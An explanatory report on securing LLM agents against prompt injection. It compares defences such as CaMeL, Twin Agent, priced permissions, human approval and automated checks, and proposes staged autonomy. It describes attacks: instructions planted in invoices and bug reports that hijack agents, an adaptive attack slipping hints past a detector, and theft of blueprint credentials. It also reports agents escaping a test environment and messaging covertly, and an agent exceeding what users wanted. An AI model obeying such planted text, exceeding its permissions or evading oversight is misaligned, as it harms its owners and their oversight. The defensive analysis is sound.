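In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees, so they describe six designs for agents with narrower jobs.

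| Design | How it works | What malicious text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Mislead the choice, if it is in the user's request |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside text | Change the details of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
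| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads outside text and stores its answers where the planner can use them without seeing them | Falsify the stored answers |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program that calls the tools and sends outside text to other models | Falsify the data the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Influence the search for an answer, but not the wording of the reply directly |

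Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. With a fixed plan, the assistant will read the calendar and send one email to the boss. A malicious calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says, and a false message from a trusted employee might do a lot of damage.

Even a short list of permitted actions can be dangerous. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that may only search for files and move them. An attacker could still have it find confidential files and move them to a public folder. Restricting the reading model's output is safer, because a model that can output only yes or no can't pass on a new instruction.

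How much usefulness an agent loses under these designs depends on its job. The researchers expect an email assistant to lose little from a fixed plan, since a stranger's message should rarely decide what the assistant does next. An agent that answers questions from a database would lose more, because it can't tell whether the search results answer the question if it can't look at them. The safest of their coding agents sees outside code only as a strictly formatted description, perhaps with names of at most 30 characters, so it can't read the documentation or learn from examples. These are judgements about ten hypothetical agents, and the researchers didn't measure the losses.

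### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. Willison welcomed it after seeing very little progress against prompt injection for two and a half years.

CaMeL has a planning model with access to tools and a reading model without any. If a manager asks it to pay this month's invoice from a supplier, the planning model sees only that request and writes a short program to find the invoice, get the amount and pay the supplier. The reading model extracts the amount, and ordinary software passes it to the payment tool. *SPA* (2026) explains that the planning model never sees the values the program handles. An instruction in the invoice therefore can't add a step to the plan.

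The amount could still be false, so CaMeL also enforces policies about where data may go and what tools may do with it. A company could forbid payments to an account number that came from an email. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes that CaMeL depends on correct policies and a trustworthy user request. Data may also leak indirectly, or through a series of steps that the policies allow individually.

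In a test reported in *Twin Agent* (Hu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026), CaMeL stopped every attack on AgentDojo but completed only 30 of 97 tasks, while an undefended agent completed 60. To save money, the researchers gave CaMeL's planner three attempts at each task instead of the usual ten, but they put its completion rate with ten attempts at only about 35%. They also used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model by current standards. According to *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026), the undefended agent in the original CaMeL study completed 84% of the tasks, so the loss may be smaller with a model that is better at writing plans.

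A better planner can't solve every problem, because some tasks require an agent to read something before it can decide what to do. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with more of these tasks. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that the user's request fully specified only 18 of its 60 tasks. In the other 42, the agent had to find out which action to take or fill in a missing detail as it worked. AutoDojo reports that CaMeL completed none of AgentDyn's tasks with any of the models tested. No attacks succeeded either, but blocking attacks has little value if the agent can't complete any tasks. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each new setting, which may partly explain the result.

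Other defences also seem to reduce an agent's usefulness less on AgentDojo than on AgentDyn. The best defence in AgentDyn's comparison was a model that Meta had trained to resist prompt injection. While under attack, it completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's.

Planning ahead is especially hard on a computer screen, where a window may open in the wrong place or not at all. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted the design to computer use. Its plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 points where the program could branch, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

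Less strict designs can interfere much less with an agent's work. *PACE* (2026) describes Progent as a set of rules about which tools an agent may use and with what details. Progent doesn't require the agent to plan everything first. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* reports that Progent cut successful attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. Without attacks, the share of tasks completed fell only from 79.4% to 76.3%. Under attack, it rose from 54.0% to 61.3%, presumably because fewer attacks distracted the agent. But Progent leaves more to the model than CaMeL does, and it won't stop an attack that needs only a call the rules allow.

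### Twin Agent

Hu and colleagues designed Twin Agent to keep most of CaMeL's security without requiring a complete plan. It has an Explore Agent, which reads untrusted text but can't do anything important, and a Safe Agent, which can act but can't read that text. The Explore Agent sends the Safe Agent short hints about what to do next.

The Explore Agent can see what the Safe Agent has done so far, so it needs to send only what is missing. If the task is to fix a bug, a hint might name the faulty function without repeating the whole bug report. The researchers limited hints to 100 characters in some tests and 200 in others, and used a detector to block suspicious ones. The limit relies on attackers being unable to fit a persuasive instruction into so little space. The tests suggest that longer hints make the agent both more useful and easier to attack.

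These are their AgentDojo results, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.9% | 41.5% |
| CaMeL | 30.9% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.9% | 0.1% |

Twin Agent completed only one more task overall than the undefended agent, so the result doesn't show that the design makes agents better at their work. It did better in the office, bank and travel tasks, but completed only 66.7% of the tasks in the messaging program Slack, compared with 90.5% for the undefended agent. Perhaps the Slack tasks required passing on more text than fits into a hint.

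Hu and colleagues also tested Twin Agent on 232 software bugs, with a malicious instruction planted in each bug report. An undefended agent using GPT-5.2 followed the instruction 97.0% of the time. Completely isolating the agent that acted from the one that read the reports stopped every attack but left every bug unfixed. Twin Agent also stopped every attack, and it fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the undefended agent.

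The researchers then designed an attack specifically for Twin Agent. They generated short malicious hints with a program and planted instructions telling the Explore Agent to forward them, which it did every time. At least one malicious hint got past the detector in 57 of the 232 cases, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11 (4.7%). The attack never worked when the researchers ran those 11 cases five more times each, so they attributed the 11 successes to chance. That isn't very reassuring, because an attacker who can try repeatedly may need only one success.

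Twin Agent cost about twice as much to run as an ordinary agent on the bug-fixing tasks. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the design offers no formal guarantee. The Safe Agent still has all the permissions it needs for the job, so a hint that misleads it can do as much damage as a successful attack on an undefended agent.

### Authority that is leased and priced

Parkinson and colleagues propose "elastic least privilege", in which an agent starts with very little authority and pays to hold more. They haven't tested whether it works, and their numbers are illustrative.

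The owner sets a small baseline of permissions that the agent always has, and a wider range that it may request. The organisation sets a ceiling, which lists operations and combinations that the agent is never allowed. In the main example, the forbidden combination is the one in Meta's Rule of Two. Any permission above the baseline is a temporary lease, which uses up part of a budget that refills over time.

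The price depends on what a permission allows. Reading has a weight of 1, writing has a weight of 3, and administering, which means changing settings or other people's access, has a weight of 9. The system adds up the weights of all the leased permissions and multiplies the total by a number that rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination:

cost per minute = total weight × 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

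Here, φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent would have if the request were granted. With one of the three properties, φ is 1/3 and the multiplier is 1.5. With two, φ is 2/3 and the multiplier is 3. With all three, φ is 1 and calculating the multiplier would mean dividing by zero, so the system refuses the request whatever the budget.

| Properties held | Multiplier | Reading, per minute | Writing, per minute | Administering, per minute |
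|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| One | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 13.5 |
| Two | 3 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| All three | Refused | Refused | Refused | Refused |

Suppose an agent that reads strangers' bug reports has to repair a public project. It already has one property, untrusted input. Reading the project's code uses 1.5 units per minute. Writing to a public project adds another property, external communication, so reading and writing together use (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units per minute.

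The agent can see these prices before it acts. In the example, it reads for six minutes to find the fault, requests permission to write, and finishes six minutes later. Repeated requests raise the price, so each of the last six minutes costs 14 units instead of 12, and the whole job costs 93. If the agent had leased both permissions for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 240 units and been able to write for more than three times as long.

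Parkinson and colleagues also work through an attack in which a bug report contains an instruction to collect private code and publish it. The agent starts with 600 units, gets 5 more each minute, and requests access to one private project per minute. Each request increases the number of units needed for the next. By the eighth project, the agent is using 49.3 units per minute and doesn't have enough left for a ninth. The system asks the owner about the extra projects in a single message, and the request looks odd because the agent is only supposed to be summarising bug reports. When the units run out, the agent loses access to all eight projects.

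But the ceiling prevents the theft, while the prices only limit how much code the hijacked agent can see and for how long. Because the agent has read both untrusted text and private code, the system won't let it write to a public project. This restriction lasts for the rest of the session, even after the agent loses access to the private code, because it may still retain what it read.

Prices may be even less useful against fraud. A large payment takes seconds, so an agent that can afford even one minute of permission to make payments has time to send one. Parkinson and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend either forbidding irreversible actions or requiring approval for each one.

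The proposal also assumes that every permission goes through the system that sets the prices. If a tool has its own password, as many do, an agent could use the tool without paying. A hijacker could also use up the budget to stop the agent from working, or use the prices to find out which files are sensitive.

The general idea is familiar to economists, and in 2004 a group of scientific advisers called JASON proposed a version for US intelligence staff, who would get tokens to spend on risky access to documents. Later schemes for office workers relied on people wanting to save their budgets to avoid an audit. An agent doesn't fear an audit, and nobody knows whether seeing the prices would be enough to make it choose cheaper permissions. Parkinson and colleagues suggest testing this by comparing agents that see prices with agents that don't.

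### Asking a person to approve

The simplest safeguard is to have the agent ask before it does anything dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (John Hughes, March 2026) reports that Claude Code users approved 93% of permission prompts, but it doesn't give the number of prompts or users behind that figure.

People who approve most requests may still be reviewing them carefully. If 93% of the requests were harmless, approving 93% could be exactly right. To measure how well people review requests, researchers need to know which requests the reviewers should have refused.

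Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on coding tasks. At some point in each session, the researchers replaced a permission prompt with one for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer whose files were at risk. Anthropic also had a reason to publish the comparison, because it was replacing most of these prompts with an automated check. But low stakes alone don't easily explain the decline during a session, since the stakes were just as low at the start. By August, Anthropic put the approval rate among actual Claude Code users at 97%.

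The automated check blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. It uses a language model that receives only the user's messages and the actions the agent proposes. It doesn't receive web pages, files or the agent's explanations, so an attacker can't easily use them to get an action approved. In a separate test, none of 720 attacks on each of three Claude models succeeded with the check switched on. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time without the check, so the test provides little evidence of how much the check helps.

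In March, Hughes reported that the check had missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data. He warned that it could be worse than carefully reviewing every action. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review important changes to systems in use.

To see what these catch rates could mean for an attacker, take the payment agent from earlier, which brought a thief an average of $200 per attempt at a cost of $150. If a tired reviewer stopped 13.6% of the fraudulent payments, the expected profit would fall from $50 to about $23, so the attack would still be worthwhile. A check that stopped 89% would turn it into a loss of $128. But if attacks became 90% cheaper, the thief would make about $7 per attempt despite the check. (Catch rates for payments may be quite different from those for code.)

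People may review an agent's requests more carefully if it makes fewer of them. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Users surely reject some plans for their quality rather than their safety, but the rejections show that they do read plans. However, approving a plan protects users only if the agent has to stick to it.

A system can also limit its approval requests to risky actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) tested agents that track which information is private or untrusted and ask a person only when an action would break a rule about that information. On AgentDojo, they needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without this tracking and completed the same share of tasks.

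### What if the hijack succeeds?

A test of whether a design reduces the value of a hijack should assume that the attacker has already fooled the model. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this by inserting the attacker's chosen action directly into an agent's work on AgentDojo and checking whether the surrounding software blocks it.

| Design | What a successful hijacker can still do | Does it reduce the value of a hijack? |
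|---|---|---|
| Rule of Two | Anything the two remaining properties allow | Yes, especially for stealing data |
| Lowered authority | Only what the author of the text could already do | Yes, almost to nothing |
| CaMeL | Falsify details in the planned steps, within its policies | Yes |
| Twin Agent | Anything the Safe Agent is allowed to do | Hardly; it mainly makes success less likely |
| Elastic least privilege | Anything below the ceiling that the budget can pay for | Yes, through the ceiling, but less for quick actions |
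| Human approval | Anything the person approves | No, it only makes success less likely |

Lowering the agent's authority is the strongest protection in theory, but it rules out much of the work that companies want agents to do. CaMeL allows more of that work but leaves many tasks unfinished. For an agent with great authority, I would trust either approach more than Twin Agent, despite Twin Agent's better scores, because those scores depend on a model continuing to resist attacks.

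None of these designs can remove the danger when an agent's job requires the same kind of action that could cause harm. Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, argue strongly for enforcing permissions outside the model, but acknowledge that somebody who is allowed to send email can still send harmful email. Software can block actions the owner has forbidden, but it can't tell whether a permitted payment is a good idea unless the owner can turn that judgement into a rule.

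Suppose a company gives its procurement agent a fixed plan, limits it to known suppliers and blocks any change to their bank details. A hijacker can no longer send the money to a new account. But a dishonest supplier on the approved list can still bill the company $60,000 for work it never did. The supplier can do this without prompt injection, by sending a convincing false invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about an agent that sorts invoices. If each file can only influence whether the system counts it as an invoice, a malicious file can achieve no more than a real invoice in its place would.

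## How can agents be given more autonomy without creating larger targets?

A company that trusts its agents more usually gives them more permissions, checks on them less often and connects more of them to one another. Each change makes a hijack more dangerous, but a company can make one without the others. For example, it can let an agent work longer between checks without giving it new permissions.

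Autonomy is how much an agent may do before a person checks its work. An agent with permission to delete a database has great authority, but it has little autonomy if it must ask a person every time. An agent that spends a week reading public web pages unsupervised has a lot of autonomy, even though its permissions allow very little. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction and adds that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it.

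### What each change does to the expected harm

For an attack that continues until somebody stops it, the loss is roughly:

loss = loss per hour × hours until the owner cuts off access × number of agents the attacker controls

Suppose a hijacked agent can pay out $5,000 an hour, and its owner takes eight hours to notice and one more to revoke its credentials. The loss is $45,000. The loss would double to $90,000 if the agent's hourly limit doubled, if the owner took 18 hours to cut off access instead of nine, or if the agent could get a second agent like it to make payments too. If all three happened, the loss would be $360,000, eight times the original.

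Supervision matters less for attacks that finish quickly. A hijacker who copies a mailbox in ten minutes does about the same damage whether the owner checks on the agent daily or weekly.

Autonomy and connections also make a hijack more likely. An agent that works alone overnight reads more text from strangers between checks, and nobody sees the attacks that fail. If ten agents can all give instructions to a separate agent that pays suppliers, an attacker has to fool only one of the ten. If the attacker has a 1% chance of fooling each agent, the chance of gaining control over payments is about 9.6%, assuming that the attempts are independent and the payment agent obeys.

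### Least autonomy

Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to measure what an agent can reach through others. Least privilege limits the permissions that each agent holds. "Least autonomy" also counts the permissions of every agent it can influence, directly or through a chain. By this measure, an agent that can only write notes has great reach if the payment agent acts on those notes. (Parisel's "autonomy" is therefore about connections, not about how long an agent works unsupervised.)

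One agent can influence another if it can write to something the other reads, or if the two can exchange messages. Parisel assumes that messages carry influence both ways, because an agent that hands out a task also reads the answer. Companies already use agents that delegate tasks like this. *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes agents that pass tasks to agents with different credentials and receive results that depend on those agents' permissions.

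To decide which connections matter most, Parisel measures how far apart two resources are in the organisation:

distance = multiplier × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth of the lowest unit the two resources share, counting the whole company as 0. The multiplier ranges from 1 for ordinary resources to 2 for the most sensitive, and is based on the more sensitive of the two.

| Lowest unit that both resources share | D | Distance before the multiplier | With a multiplier of 1.75 |
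|---|---|---|---|
| The whole company | 0 | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| A division | 1 | 0.125 | 0.219 |
| A department | 2 | 0.031 | 0.055 |
| A team | 3 | 0.008 | 0.014 |

Each level further down divides the distance by four. Since the multiplier can at most double it, sensitivity never outweighs a whole level.

In Parisel's example, a finance agent can write to the treasury's wire transfers and to a queue of signing authorisations. Both belong to the finance department, so the agent's own permissions have a span of 0.055. An engineering agent reads that queue and can also read the manifest for a software release. The wire transfers and the manifest are in the same division but different departments, so counting the engineering agent's permissions quadruples the finance agent's span to 0.219.

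Both agents score below Parisel's example limit of 0.5 for a single agent. The pair still fails because the finance agent can both authorise the engineering agent's access and influence its actions. Another agent influences no other agent but fails with a score of 0.875, because it writes audit evidence and reads legal records, which are connected only at the level of the whole company.

A system satisfies least autonomy if it meets three conditions. No agent's reach, including its reach through other agents, exceeds the limit. The owner has explicitly allowed every significant connection. No group of agents can combine powers that the company meant to keep separate.

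### What the distance leaves out

The formula measures distance on an organisation chart rather than harm. Two actions on the same resource are zero apart, so an agent that can both read a bank account and empty it scores zero. Parisel acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish reading from deleting and that its labels don't cover financial loss.

The chart is also partly arbitrary. If the company in the example moved its legal department into the operations division, the agent with a score of 0.875 would drop to 0.219 and pass, even though its access had not changed.

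Parisel ignores connections whose distance is below a threshold the company chooses, and some of those may be dangerous. For example, Cline's triage agent could write to storage that the publishing job read, which is the kind of connection Parisel looks for. But the agent and the job belonged to the same project, so the connection's distance might have been below the threshold.

The model is also static, so it doesn't include the time an owner needs to revoke access. It covers only connections that somebody has mapped. In an OpenAI test that became public in July 2026, AI agents escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had deliberately left some safeguards off for the test. According to Pogorelec, the independent evaluator METR found that about 1,200 agents that were meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than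 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. A map of the intended connections would not have included any of these links between agents.

Parisel hasn't tested how many real problems the method finds, and the method relies on each company to supply an accurate chart, labels and threshold. Its most useful part may be the underlying question of who reads what an agent writes and what those readers can do, which an owner can ask without any arithmetic.

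### The services that issue agents' credentials

To limit what agents can reach, a company has to know which agents it has and be able to revoke their access. It can do both through a central service that registers agents and issues their credentials. Such a service can have more authority than any of its agents, much as a domain controller has more than the accounts it authenticates.

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a developer creates agents from a template called a blueprint. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) explains that the blueprint holds the login credentials, while each agent holds its own permissions. An attacker who steals a blueprint's credentials may therefore gain access to all the agents created from it.

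Datadog Security Labs points out in *Entra Agent ID* (2026) that agents made from one blueprint can belong to different organisations. If a software company supplies an agent to 500 customers, an attacker who takes over its blueprint could reach all 500. The customers can do little to prevent this because they don't control the blueprint. In a follow-up, Datadog Security Labs advises them to review the permissions of agents made from other companies' blueprints, which limits the damage from a takeover but doesn't make one less likely.

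In November 2026, the security firm Proofpoint showed how an attacker might abuse an agent approval without stealing a password. *250 агентов в облаке, и все с чужими правами* (Antipov, 2026) reports that if someone approved a malicious blueprint, the attacker could create up to 250 agent identities in the victim's cloud. eSecurity Planet's *BluePhishing* (2026) also describes this as a demonstration, and there is no evidence that criminals have used the technique.

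If the 250 identities all inherited the same permissions, together they could read only what one of them could. The damage depends more on who approved the access than on the number of identities, since an administrator can approve access for the whole organisation, while an ordinary employee can share only their own. But extra identities could make an attacker harder to remove, especially as some of the inherited permissions didn't appear in Microsoft's management tools during Proofpoint's tests.

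Proofpoint's *BluePhishing* (2026) traces the weakness to Microsoft's older system for application identities, which the agent system closely resembles. Russian spies found a forgotten test application in that older system with a route into executives' email. Microsoft also planned to let ordinary users create blueprints from November 2026 unless an administrator turned this off, according to Topedia Blog's *Control who can create agent blueprints in Microsoft Entra* (2026). This default could matter more than any advice Microsoft gives, because GitHub's old defaults left most workflows with permissions they may not have needed.

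Proofpoint and Datadog both sell security products and benefit from alarming findings, but their claims concern how Microsoft's system works, which other researchers can check. A demonstration doesn't show that attackers will pursue these services as they pursued domain controllers. That prediction is based mainly on how much authority the services hold.

Even if the prediction is right, a central service may be safer on average. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents with permanent keys, and thieves have a 1% chance each year of stealing any given key and taking $10,000 with it. The expected loss is $100,000 a year. Now suppose a central service replaces those keys with credentials that expire too quickly to be worth stealing, and attackers have a 0.1% chance each year of taking over the service and robbing every agent. The expected loss falls to $10,000 a year, but it now consists of a one-in-a-thousand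 chance of losing $10 million at once. (These figures are invented.)

The service's job is as narrow as a domain controller's, so the company can guard it the same way, as part of the top tier of administration. No agent should be able to change its settings.

### Agents that nobody uses

Companies can also remove some targets without giving up useful autonomy. The security firm Arrakis examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. Pogorelec reports that about 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run for 60 days but still had their credentials and connections.

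Some of these agents may run only once a quarter, so the 44% that hadn't run for 180 days are a better estimate of how many the companies had forgotten. About a quarter of the dormant agents, or about 19% of all enabled agents, would still start if they received an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Also, 19% of agents used keys that never expired.

Arrakis has a commercial interest in these findings, and its customers may not be typical. But the pattern closely resembles the neglect of service accounts on Windows networks. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says that nobody removes an unused agent's access "because in most companies nobody owns it". A company could require every agent to have a named owner and let its access expire unless the owner renews it. An agent that runs once a quarter would need a few renewals a year, and a forgotten one would lose its access automatically.

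### How much autonomy should agents have now?

In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Until security practices mature, they want organisations to prioritise "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". They also suggest that organisations consider whether they could drop a tedious process instead of automating it.

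Taken literally, this limit rules out an agent that pays suppliers. But the same guidance recommends "graduated autonomy", in which organisations extend an agent's access in phases and reduce it after failures. That would be of little use to an organisation that never went beyond low-risk tasks, so the agencies presumably expect to relax the limit eventually.

In July, after the Hugging Face incident, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published softer advice in its own name. The directorate encourages organisations to keep adopting AI, start with lower-risk uses and increase autonomy "only as confidence and assurance measures mature". It also refers readers to the May guidance, so it may have changed its emphasis more than its view.

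According to slides from Microsoft (2026), 46% of leaders surveyed report using AI and agents "to fully automate workflows or processes". The figure doesn't separate high-risk tasks, such as paying suppliers, from low-risk ones, such as filing meeting notes. Microsoft also sells the software, so it has an interest in reporting wide use. The same slides list excessive permissions and "agent sprawl" among the risks.

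AI developers have extended autonomy too. Anthropic made Claude Code's automated check the default this year, so programmers now approve far fewer actions themselves. Since people rarely refused even dangerous commands, the change probably reduces safety only slightly, but the agent's permissions are still just as valuable to a hijacker.

Others think that companies can manage agents largely with the identity systems they already have. Kasselman and colleagues, whose employers include OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and the identity company Okta, argue that companies can use existing standards to identify agents, give them short-lived credentials and tell services when to stop accepting those credentials. A working group at the internet's main standards body has since adopted their draft. Okta's Jason Fehrenbach similarly recommends managing agents like other privileged accounts and giving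 them access only when they need it (Prince, 2026, *Why AI agents must be treated as privileged users*, published by Okta).

Fehrenbach also recommends a standard under which a company's identity service, rather than each application, decides which agents may connect. The company could then cut off a hijacked agent everywhere at once, but the identity service would become a more valuable target for attackers.

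Identity systems are necessary, but they don't determine how much an agent should be allowed to do. Kasselman and colleagues explicitly leave out how to turn a task into a set of permissions, which is the hardest part of applying least privilege to agents. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) adds that employees are restrained by more than their permissions. A clerk who can pay suppliers also has a manager, professional duties and a job to lose, so permissions that are safe for the clerk may be too broad for an agent.

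### A rule for extending autonomy in stages

The six agencies recommend gradual extension but don't say how an owner can tell that a particular agent is ready. One way is for the owner to set the largest loss it will accept from a single hijack and give the agent more autonomy only after showing that a hijacker would probably get less than that. The owner needs to know four things:

- **Reach:** everything the agent can change or reveal, including through other agents and shared storage.
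- **Time to detect:** how long a harmful action goes unnoticed.
- **Time to revoke:** how long the agent can keep acting after somebody notices.
- **Reversibility:** how much of the damage the owner can undo, and at what cost.

An agent that has paid 1,000 invoices correctly is probably competent, but it may never have faced an attack, so its record doesn't show how quickly the staff would stop one. The owner can learn more from a rehearsal, in which somebody arranges a harmless false payment without warning the staff and measures how long they take to notice it and cut off the agent.

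| Stage | What the agent may do without approval | What the owner should show first |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Read what the task requires and draft actions for a person | Reach: a complete list of what the agent can read and influence, and no way for it to send private data out |
| 2. Act reversibly | Take actions that the owner can cancel or undo | Reversibility: in rehearsals, staff notice a harmful action, revoke access and undo the action in time |
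| 3. Act irreversibly, within a limit | Take small actions that the owner can't undo | Time to detect and revoke: the most a hijacker could take before losing access is below the accepted loss |
| 4. Influence other agents | Produce results that other agents act on | Reach, measured again: the total loss through all the connected agents is still below the accepted loss |

The owner should change one thing at a time, since a rehearsal with one agent and a daily check shows little about how ten agents would perform with a weekly check. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) proposes a sensible way to move between stages. Under its proposal, an agent can't promote itself, and promotion requires evidence and a person's recorded approval. Demotion is automatic when the agent's performance declines.

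The autonomy an agent can earn should also have a limit. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) argues that this limit must stay fixed no matter how well the agent performs. Otherwise, an agent that behaves well for long enough could gain authority that nobody would have granted it at the start.

Evidence for a promotion can also go out of date. A new model, a new tool or a change in the agent's instructions may make old rehearsals irrelevant. In one of Shajari's examples, a trading agent that was tested in ordinary markets loses some authority when markets become turbulent, even though the agent hasn't changed. An order that the system approved earlier may still be in a queue, so the software has to check the agent's authority again when it places the order. Shajari tested this design only in trading, with a simulated broker.

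### Testing the rule on the procurement agent

The company in the agencies' scenario skipped all the stages by giving its procurement agent broad access at the start. Suppose it follows the rule instead and accepts a loss of up to $14,000 per hijack. That is just below $15,000, the break-even point for attacks on the payment agent in the earlier example after attacks became 90% cheaper.

At stage 1, the agent reads invoices and contracts and drafts payments, which a clerk sends. The company lists everything connected to the agent, including the minor tool that let the attacker in, and removes any access that tool doesn't need.

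At stage 2, the agent schedules payments by itself, but the finance system holds each one for 24 hours, during which staff can cancel it. That is long enough if staff in rehearsals always notice false payments within ten hours and need another hour to cancel them, but too short if they sometimes take 30 hours to notice. A longer hold does the company little harm when suppliers allow 30 days for payment.

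Holding an agent's payments before they go out only helps if someone reviews them during the hold. Since a hijacked agent's payments look like its usual ones, staff need an independent check, such as matching each payment to an order that a different employee placed.

At stage 3, the agent can send small payments to known suppliers immediately. If staff need two days to detect a false payment and revoke access, a limit of $7,000 in any 24 hours keeps the maximum loss to $14,000. If they cut the two days to half a day, the limit can rise only to $14,000 with the same maximum loss, because a hijacker can spend a whole day's allowance in minutes, so the company still needs a limit even when detection is faster.

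The company's largest regular invoice is $60,000, so payments of that size always go through the hold. A person also has to approve any change to a supplier's bank details, however well the agent performs.

The agent can therefore still process every regular invoice, while a hijacker can take only $14,000 through immediate payments. A payment limit alone couldn't both allow $60,000 invoices and make attacks unprofitable, but adding the hold can if staff reliably catch false payments. If a hijacker also schedules one false payment of $60,000 and staff miss 5% of such payments, the hijack is worth an average of $17,000, and attacks become profitable again. To keep attacks unprofitable, staff would have to catch more than 98% of these payments.

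In the scenario, other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs, although nobody decided that they should. The rule classes this reliance as stage 4 and requires the company to approve each connection. If a second agent releases goods when the procurement agent confirms an order, a hijacker could steal the goods as well as the money. The second agent should check the order itself, or the company should lower both agents' limits so that the combined loss stays within $14,000.

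The six agencies would probably object to stages 2 to 4, because payments and contracts are sensitive even when the amounts are small. The rule is more permissive than their May advice but stricter than giving an agent a clerk's permissions on its first day. It also depends on rehearsals that a patient attacker might get past.

For private data, the rule comes close to the agencies' position. Staff can't retrieve a copied contract the way they can cancel a payment, and copying it takes minutes. No realistic improvement in detection would change this. An agent that reads confidential contracts should therefore not be able to write freely to strangers, and a person would have to write the emails to new suppliers or check the agent's drafts. The company would lose some of the convenience it wanted from the agent.
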